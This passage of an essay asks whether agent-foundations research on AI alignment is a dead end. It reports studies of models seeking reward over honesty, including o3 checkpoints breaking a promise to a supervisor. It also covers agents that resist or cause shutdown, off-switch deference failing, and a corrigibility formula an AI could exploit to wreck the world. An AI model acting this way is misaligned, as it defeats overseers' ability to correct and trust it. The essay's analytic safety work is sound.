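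*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) questions whether a model's preferences follow a single ranking at all. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking plus random noise of the usual kind, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four sets of questions, and found more violations of this rule than any single noisy ranking could explain. For example, when one OpenAI model had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it preferred hitting a male athlete to hitting a male executive, and hitting the executive to hitting an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

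A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did, as if the answers sometimes followed one set of values and sometimes another. This is consistent with the 94.4% figure, because a single ranking can correctly predict which option a model usually picks and still be wrong about how often the model picks it.

It also isn't clear that the extra rankings are values. One of the smallest models needed nearly five rankings to account for its answers about which American city has more people, but that question doesn't involve values, and the model may just have been confused about the facts. There were also exceptions, including a model from Google that needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, the cities, and a set of questions about radioactive isotopes, but about three for jokes. All seven models were fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues had found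 the most coherence in large ones.

### Goals that come from training

What training rewards may be a better place to look for goals. Developers train models using an automated grader that scores the models' outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in either case.

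*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that didn't include safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, the documents said the reverse.

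In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

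Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents were about harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, the gap between them changed much less, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone.

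The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the additional training could have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary from one kind of task to another. This differs from an agent with one fixed goal, but it is close to the problem Demski and Garrabrant described, in which a search finds a solution that has its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant said only that this might happen, so the evidence gives their theory modest support. It still shows that at least one problem in agent foundations applies to trained networks, perhaps better than it applies to hand-built systems.

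Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a reason to expect something messier. They split a model's errors into bias, the errors it makes consistently, and variance, the errors that change from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

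incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

In tests of science questions, programming and safety, models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

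Their measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can score as more incoherent while behaving less erratically. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.50, of which 40% is variance, and a large model has a total error of 0.10, of which 80% is variance. The large model is twice as incoherent by this measure, but its variance is only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the small model.

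Inconsistent errors also don't imply inconsistent goals. A person can try for years to start a business and make a different mistake every time. In an online discussion of incoherence, one participant agreed that Google was probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, although it is far more capable now. Other animals would be much safer living beside worms than beside people, even if a worm's behaviour fits a single purpose better. If incoherence of this kind can increase with power, it isn't much of a safeguard.

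These experiments suggest that today's models resemble the agents in the coherence argument in some ways. The experiments can't refute a theorem about ideal agents, and even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't show that a model reasons like a logical inductor or could trust its successor.

They also concern only part of agent foundations. A language model faces Emmy's problem of modelling a world that contains it, whether or not its goals are coherent.

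### Results that hold for any architecture

The hope for a theory that applies to any agent comes largely from the theory of computation. Alan Turing's imaginary machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a system of rules for rewriting formulas, look nothing alike, but they can compute exactly the same functions. Turing also proved that no algorithm can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and this limit applies to every language model.

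*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* distinguishes several levels at which people can define computation. The top level is what any machine could compute with unlimited time. The lower levels are the classes of problems that need different amounts of time or memory, then what is feasible in our universe, and finally what a particular chip or brain does. Results at one level may not imply much about the next. For example, a proof that a problem is solvable in principle doesn't show that a laptop can solve it within a week.

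Nobody knows which of these levels agency belongs to. Theorists can ignore neural networks if it belongs near the top, but not if what matters about an agent depends on how training shaped it. The essay's title refers to Immanuel Kant's attempt to show that no definition of God could prove that God exists. A similar argument about agency would refute agent foundations by showing that no general definition could support the theorems people want. Nobody has found such an argument, and the essay's complaint is that people just fail at the task and abandon it.

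A theorem holds for any system that meets its conditions, however it is built, so in that sense agent foundations already has results that don't depend on architecture. But trained networks often don't meet the conditions. Löb's theorem, for example, creates an obstacle for an agent that accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. A company that uses one language model to help train the next doesn't ask for such a proof, so the theorem, though correct, doesn't tell the company whether the new model is safe.

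The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit, so even if someone showed that a language model's probabilities met the definition, we would know nothing about how accurate they will be this year.

The mismatch argument is most convincing here. One critic of agent foundations complains that its models predate large language models and are supposed to apply regardless of architecture, training data and surrounding software. A theory that general can imply too little about any actual system. But the criticism is about the results so far and doesn't rule out useful theorems whose conditions networks meet. The Google theory of agents that predict their own actions is also closer to language models than AIXI is, since language models are trained to predict too.

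### Will the theory fit better later?

Some defenders accept that the theory fits current models badly but expect this to change. A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety compared agent foundations to quantum mechanics. As physicists studied smaller things, their everyday intuitions stopped working and they had to rely on abstract mathematics. Similarly, lessons from today's chatbots may not apply to much more capable systems, which may also be closer to ideal agents.

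Commercial pressure could push AI in that direction too. Companies want models that can solve new problems requiring many steps, and a model that loses track of its goal halfway through is of little use for that. So even if intelligence doesn't automatically bring coherence, developers may train for both.

Another researcher argued that agent foundations is not mainly about future superintelligence, but also about people, animals, markets and language models, all of which are agents to some degree. Researchers have studied ideal agents mostly because the mathematics of more realistic ones is too hard. That is a reasonable way to start, but the theory's assumptions then partly reflect what people can prove, and AI may not develop in a way that matches them.

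Critics object that "it will fit later" postpones every test. If a theorist can explain any mismatch by saying the system isn't capable enough yet, no existing system can count against the theory. Altair, replying to the critic who complained about generality, described constantly worrying about whether assumptions match reality, but not yet having a theory that makes claims strong enough to check. Altair had by then been working on it for a little over three years and wouldn't have been surprised to need a few more.

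But if theory and AI are converging, as the defenders' argument implies, more capable models should already resemble ideal agents more closely than less capable ones do. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found suggest that they do, but defenders who cite this trend also have to take seriously the evidence against it, which is the errors that Hägele and colleagues measured on the hardest questions.

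Waiting is also risky if the defenders are right. If the theory starts to fit only once AI systems are too powerful for people to correct, people will have to rely on it before they can check it.

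## What evidence would show that a theoretical agenda is a dead end?

Researchers can show that a theoretical agenda is a dead end, usually with a proof or a long record of failed repairs rather than an experiment. Critics of agent foundations often complain that nothing could count against it. That complaint might be a good reason to stop funding the work, but it contradicts the claim that the field tried theory and refuted it.

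### Can anyone check work that involves no experiments?

In *Agent foundations*, Altair compares asking for experiments to asking for a soldered prototype. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks that with AI we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of learning algorithms, but we don't know what they lead to, for example how many AI systems would come to seek power as a means to other goals. If so, theorists already have enough data and need to understand it better. Altair points to cosmologists, who worked out a precise theory of the universe's origin without being able to intervene in it.

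Cosmologists can check their theory against telescope observations, but the critic who wrote the long reply to Altair argues that agent foundations has no such check. Much elegant mathematics describes nothing in the world. Researchers could test a theory of agency on people, or on AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If the theory implies nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI, which may well be as messy as people and today's models are.

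A defender responded by listing ideas that people found largely by thinking, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them. Both can be right, since a theorist can find an idea without experiments, but other people still need a way to find out if it is wrong.

Another participant compared agent foundations to string theory, arguing that both fields choose subjects that protect them from testing. String theorists study scales far too small for any experiment, and agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligence. Altair called this a misunderstanding and said that the theory is unfinished but is meant to make testable predictions about "current and near-future systems". The participant asked to see such a prediction.

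One researcher, for example, had predicted that language models would, without extra training, come reasonably close to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which favours short programs as AIXI does. They apparently do. This was a real test because the prediction could have failed, though the researcher admitted that the evidence was very loose. Anyone who thinks that good predictors favour simple patterns might have expected the same result without any theory of agents.

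In the 2026 series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 argues that asking for more "empirical grounding" settles nothing. According to one of the posts, *Bunk in AF*, believers and sceptics can agree that some of the work is bunk and would be better as experimental research. Believers want to move that work out of the field, while sceptics think it is the only part worth saving. Fernand0 concludes that agent foundations is either possible without experiments or not a field at all. This leaves out Altair's position, in which people develop the theory by proof and later test its implications. Even a purely mathematical agenda can fail by its own standards.

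### When is it reasonable to keep going?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should reject a theory when its predictions fail. His colleague Imre Lakatos noticed that good scientists often keep such theories, and thought they were often right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernicus, who proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. The shift is so small that nobody detected it until 1838.

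In Lakatos's account, scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they can change when a prediction fails. The hard core of agent foundations might be that there is a general theory of agency and that alignment needs it. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism belong to the belt, since researchers could drop either without giving up the hard core.

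A programme is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet. The first was meant to explain why Uranus strayed from its expected path, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later proposed another to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but that planet does not exist.

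Theorists who prove theorems need a different standard, and Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics suggests one. Leonhard Euler proposed that for every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician who saves the formula by declaring that hollow cubes aren't proper solids learns nothing, while one who asks why the hollow changes the answer can discover that cavities and tunnels change it in regular ways.

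By this standard, a repair to a mathematical agenda is progressive if it also answers questions it wasn't designed to answer. Reflective oracles met the standard when they led to a solution to the grain of truth problem.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected that the distinction does not establish when to give up on a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, so if waiting ten years is reasonable, it is hard to see why waiting eleven would not be. Lakatos accepted that people may keep working on such a programme if they are honest about the risk, though he thought journals could reasonably reject their papers and funders could reasonably refuse them money.

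Feyerabend was right that there is no natural deadline for abandoning a research programme. A problem can stay open for centuries without discrediting a programme that keeps producing results on other problems. Copernicus's theory implied stellar parallax, which astronomers didn't measure until 1838. But long before then, Kepler and Newton had given them excellent other reasons to believe that the Earth moves.

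A funder can act without a final verdict on a theory, because deciding whether to pursue it is different from deciding whether to accept it. But calling an agenda a dead end requires evidence about what more work would achieve. Six kinds would help, though defenders can explain each of them away.

### A proof that the goal is impossible

A proof ended at least one famous theoretical agenda. In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to prove, using only elementary methods that nobody doubted, that mathematics contains no contradictions. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Such systems seemed to include Hilbert's elementary methods, so those methods apparently couldn't prove that arithmetic is consistent either. Gerhard Gentzen did prove this in 1936, but he needed a principle that goes beyond arithmetic, so most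 logicians think he didn't achieve what Hilbert wanted.

Defenders can escape an impossibility proof by changing one of its assumptions, as Gentzen did. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The paper presents the theorems as a guide to finding a solution.

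A later proposal drops completeness and allows preferential gaps. Developers would train an agent to prefer one future to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down at any given time, so it has no reason to interfere with the button.

To close off this escape, a critic would have to prove that no agent that breaks the conditions can be both useful and safe. Refuting agent foundations as a whole would take much more. The proof that *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* calls for would have to list every level at which people could define agency, show that the list is complete, and rule out the definitions at each level.

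### A central assumption that is false of real systems

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that lets a person switch it off because it isn't sure what the person wants. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person approve or refuse it.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the model with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with 60% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, Rob does nothing, which is worth zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob should ask.

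The general theorem is that if people answer rationally, asking is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if Rob thinks the action might turn out either well or badly. Russell considered this result an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

But the proof assumes that Rob maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and learns from Alice's answer what she really wants. Neth doubts all three. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real robot could only approximate it. If there is any chance of updating wrongly, a rational agent would refuse free information in some situations.

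The assumption about Alice's answers is especially fragile. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40. Suppose also that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob misheard it or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is more than about 1.2%, this is less than 40 and Rob books without asking. The less confident Rob in the earlier example would keep asking unless about 31% of Alice's answers were misleading. So Rob's obedience depends on its initial beliefs. The off-switch model was meant to avoid having to specify exactly what a robot should value, but Neth thinks specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

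This Rob still values information, since free information can't make its decisions worse on average. It would be willing to hear what Alice thinks and then book the hotel anyway.

Neth disputes the defense that a robot which nearly always defers is safe enough, because one failure could be irreversible and nobody has given a good reason to think failures would be rare. Defenders could also look for a theorem with weaker assumptions, but Neth sees a dilemma here, because such a theorem would apply widely without proving much, and the more interesting guarantees need strong assumptions that may not hold for real AI.

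Neth's argument removes the guarantee that was this proposal's main attraction but, as Neth acknowledges, it doesn't refute the broader idea of making AI uncertain about what people want. The dilemma challenges everyone who hopes to prove that AI is safe, but it isn't an impossibility proof, and Neth allows that some assumptions might be "just right". Neth also found the problem by doing theory, so it doesn't refute theory in general.

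To show in this way that a whole agenda is a dead end, critics would have to show that its main results fail under every realistic version of the false assumption. Defenders of agent foundations could still answer that the theory will fit later, more capable systems. They could no longer give that answer if they said now how capable a system has to be before the theory should fit, and the theory then didn't fit systems that capable.

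### Repairs that lead nowhere

Later research on the off-switch model shows what useful repairs look like. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the person and the AI know different things. In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. Even though the person is perfectly rational, the best plan for both can include the assistant sometimes running the code without asking.

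*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, so developers shouldn't build AI on models that ignore uncertainty. Neither paper restores the original guarantee, but designers can learn something from each that wasn't in the original model.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had more trouble with *CAST*, an agenda that proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and shut it down. Harms tried to express this goal as a formula for how much power a person has, and found the following year that an AI maximising the formula would try to ruin the world.

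In a simplified form, the formula is

power = average of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values that a person might have, drawn at random, and v(…) is how good an outcome is according to v. The outcome that the AI brings about is f, which depends on the person's real values (the first argument) and the values that their actions reveal (the second). The first term is high if the AI acts on the values that people's actions reveal. Harms subtracted the second term as a baseline, so that people count as having no power if their actions make no difference.

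The AI can also raise its score by making the second term as low as possible. It can tell the two cases apart because the person's real and revealed values always match in the second term and almost never match in the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outcome is worth 10 according to the values the AI served and 0 according to any others, but a wrecked world is worth −10 according to all of them. An obedient AI scores 10 − 0 = 10. An AI that obeys when a person's actions don't match their values, and wrecks the world when they do, scores 10 − (−10) = 20. Real people's actions usually match their values, so this AI would wreck the world.

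Harms considered dropping the second term, but then an AI with ambiguous instructions might gather power until they became clearer, because power is useful for most of the values the person might have. Harms also considered adding a third set of values, but this made the formula more complicated and kept the worrying minus sign. Harms recommended keeping the formula only as a warning.

The error invalidates the formula, but Harms still thinks corrigibility is a promising target. Two other corrections weaken the agenda more. Harms had hoped that developers could build a roughly corrigible AI and improve it step by step. But a small change to an AI might greatly change how corrigible it is, and perfect corrigibility might even require a completely different design. Developers might also remove a problem's visible signs without solving it. Harms thinks they would need a good theory of how minds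 work to know what else to check, so this case gives little reason to abandon theory.

It is too early to say that repairs to CAST lead nowhere. Few people had checked Harms's mathematics, and Harms told Wilbin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no experimental work had followed the proposal. Defenders of any agenda can say that the next repair will succeed, but that becomes hard to believe once several people have made a series of repairs that each fixed only the latest counterexample.

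### A rival that solves the same problem

Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, but they abandoned it only when Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy. Empirical alignment is the obvious rival to agent foundations. If experiments produced methods that reliably aligned even superhuman AI, few people would care whether anyone had defined agency.

That hasn't happened yet. Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems are not aligned with what people intend. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. One person who replied was much more pessimistic and saw no current technique with a chance of working on far more capable systems. But if Christiano is right, the rival approach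 can probably work, at least in principle, and agent foundations may be unnecessary even if it is sound.

Defenders of a theoretical agenda could say that any success of experimental methods so far was on an easier problem, because an AI that behaves well while people can correct it might stop when they can't. To make this defence testable, theorists would have to say in advance which abilities should make the experimental methods fail. If the methods kept working on systems with those abilities, the defence would fail. This test is dangerous, since a failure of the methods might mean that people had lost control of the AI.

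### Missed milestones

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early account of the centre's plan, divides it into three challenges: defining "explanation" formally, finding explanations for what networks do, and checking whether a given case of some behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected "significant progress" on the definition and the checking within six months, and considered finding the explanations the main risk. ARC set this milestone in advance, but "significant progress" is so vague that ARC and its critics could easily disagree about whether it had met the target.

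In a 2026 essay, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers unnecessary. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano thinks it would be a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks that ARC trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One has only 432 adjustable parameters. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest of them to its own standard. He also says ARC would give up on a method if the computation it needs grows faster with the size of the network than the computation needed for training.

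A missed milestone counts heavily against an agenda only if a sound agenda would probably have met it. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound. If a sound agenda would meet the milestone 80% of the time and a dead end 10% of the time, missing it lowers that chance to about 9%. If the milestone was so ambitious that a sound agenda would meet it only 20% of the time and a dead end 2% of the time, missing it lowers the chance only to 26%.

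When an agenda misses a milestone, its defenders can say that the milestone was a poor one or that they found something better to work on. Either explanation is much less convincing if they wrote down beforehand what would count as failure, and even less so if they let someone else judge the result.

### Able people stuck at the same obstacle

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left after becoming very sceptical that its agenda could work. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives his reasons. ARC wants a program to search for a mathematical explanation of what a network does while developers are training it. The explanation would be far too complicated for people to read, but other programs could use it to detect when the network was behaving well for a bad reason, such as deceiving its testers. A score for the quality of each explanation would guide the search.

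The central obstacle is that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appear together in its training data, and the search should accept this without an explanation. ARC needs a score that distinguishes this case from a model that behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, which the search should not accept unexplained because the reason could be deception.

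The natural idea of rewarding deeper explanations doesn't work. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting these facts. A search rewarded for depth would look for Newton's theory of gravity. It could need far more computing power than training did, and use up what it had before it reached anything related to deception. ARC's answer is that the search has to explain only as much as the model knows. Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise, and worries that it treats the model too much like a person.

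ARC's agenda also depends on its belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than its statement. Mathematicians could test this belief without looking at a network. The Hadamard conjecture may be a counterexample. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. When Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but nobody at ARC had found a simple reason for it. ARC is more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason. But until ARC formally defines "explanation", nobody can prove that no short explanation exists.

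Matolcsi's reasons for leaving are much better evidence than the departure itself. They are specific enough for other people to check, and ARC recommended the posts to its own readers. One ARC researcher agreed, after thinking it over, that no realistic use of the explanations could avoid the obstacle. But researchers who understood the obstacle still disagreed about how likely the ambitious plan was to succeed. Matolcsi put the chance at about zero, while colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20%.

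A later reply in defence of ARC says there is now a fairly clear line between what a network has learned about the world and what it computes, so ARC can start with networks that only compute. This is a good example of defenders ruling out one of their own excuses, because if ARC fails to explain those networks, it won't be able to blame learned facts like Obama's name.

Matolcsi's objection threatens ARC's whole agenda but doesn't show that it's a dead end, because nobody has proved that the obstacle is permanent. The objection doesn't apply to most of agent foundations, where researchers aren't trying to explain particular networks.

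When able researchers are stuck, an agenda's defenders can say that someone just needs to find the missing idea, as happened with neural networks after Widrow's group gave up. Critics can answer by showing why the researchers are stuck, as Löb's theorem does for agents that insist on proving their successors' reasoning sound. Without such a theorem, the best evidence would be detailed records from several separate, well-funded groups that all failed at the same point.

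### How agent foundations measures up

An impossibility proof that covered the whole goal would be enough by itself to show that agent foundations is a dead end. The other signs only make this more or less likely, and they can overlap. For example, if researchers are stuck because one of their assumptions is false, the lack of progress and the false assumption should count as one sign.

The sign about repairs is also easy to apply too generously. Researchers are still producing new mathematics, including a 2026 paper by Vanessa Kosoy on predicting sequences that is tagged *Agent foundations* on LessWrong, so the programme isn't degenerating by the standard for mathematical agendas. But Lakatos's standard for science requires new predictions about the world that come true, and the programme has very little of that kind to show beyond the loose result about language models and Solomonoff's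 predictor.

| Sign | Agent foundations in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that the goal is impossible | Not met | Theorems rule out some designs for self-improvement and shutdown, but not a general theory of agency |
| A central assumption that is false of the systems that matter | Partly met | Companies didn't build AI from parts they understood, but nobody knows how coherent the goals of more capable AI will be |
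| Repeated repairs that yield no new results | Not met | Reflective oracles helped to solve a problem they weren't designed for, though few results concern real systems |
| A rival that solves the same problem | Not met | Experimental methods don't yet reliably align even current models |
| Missed milestones set in advance | Unknown | Researchers published hardly any milestones with dates |
| Able, well-funded researchers stuck at the same obstacle | Partly met | Theorists still have no agreed account of actions an agent knows it won't take, but few people have tried, and MIRI kept many of its attempts private |
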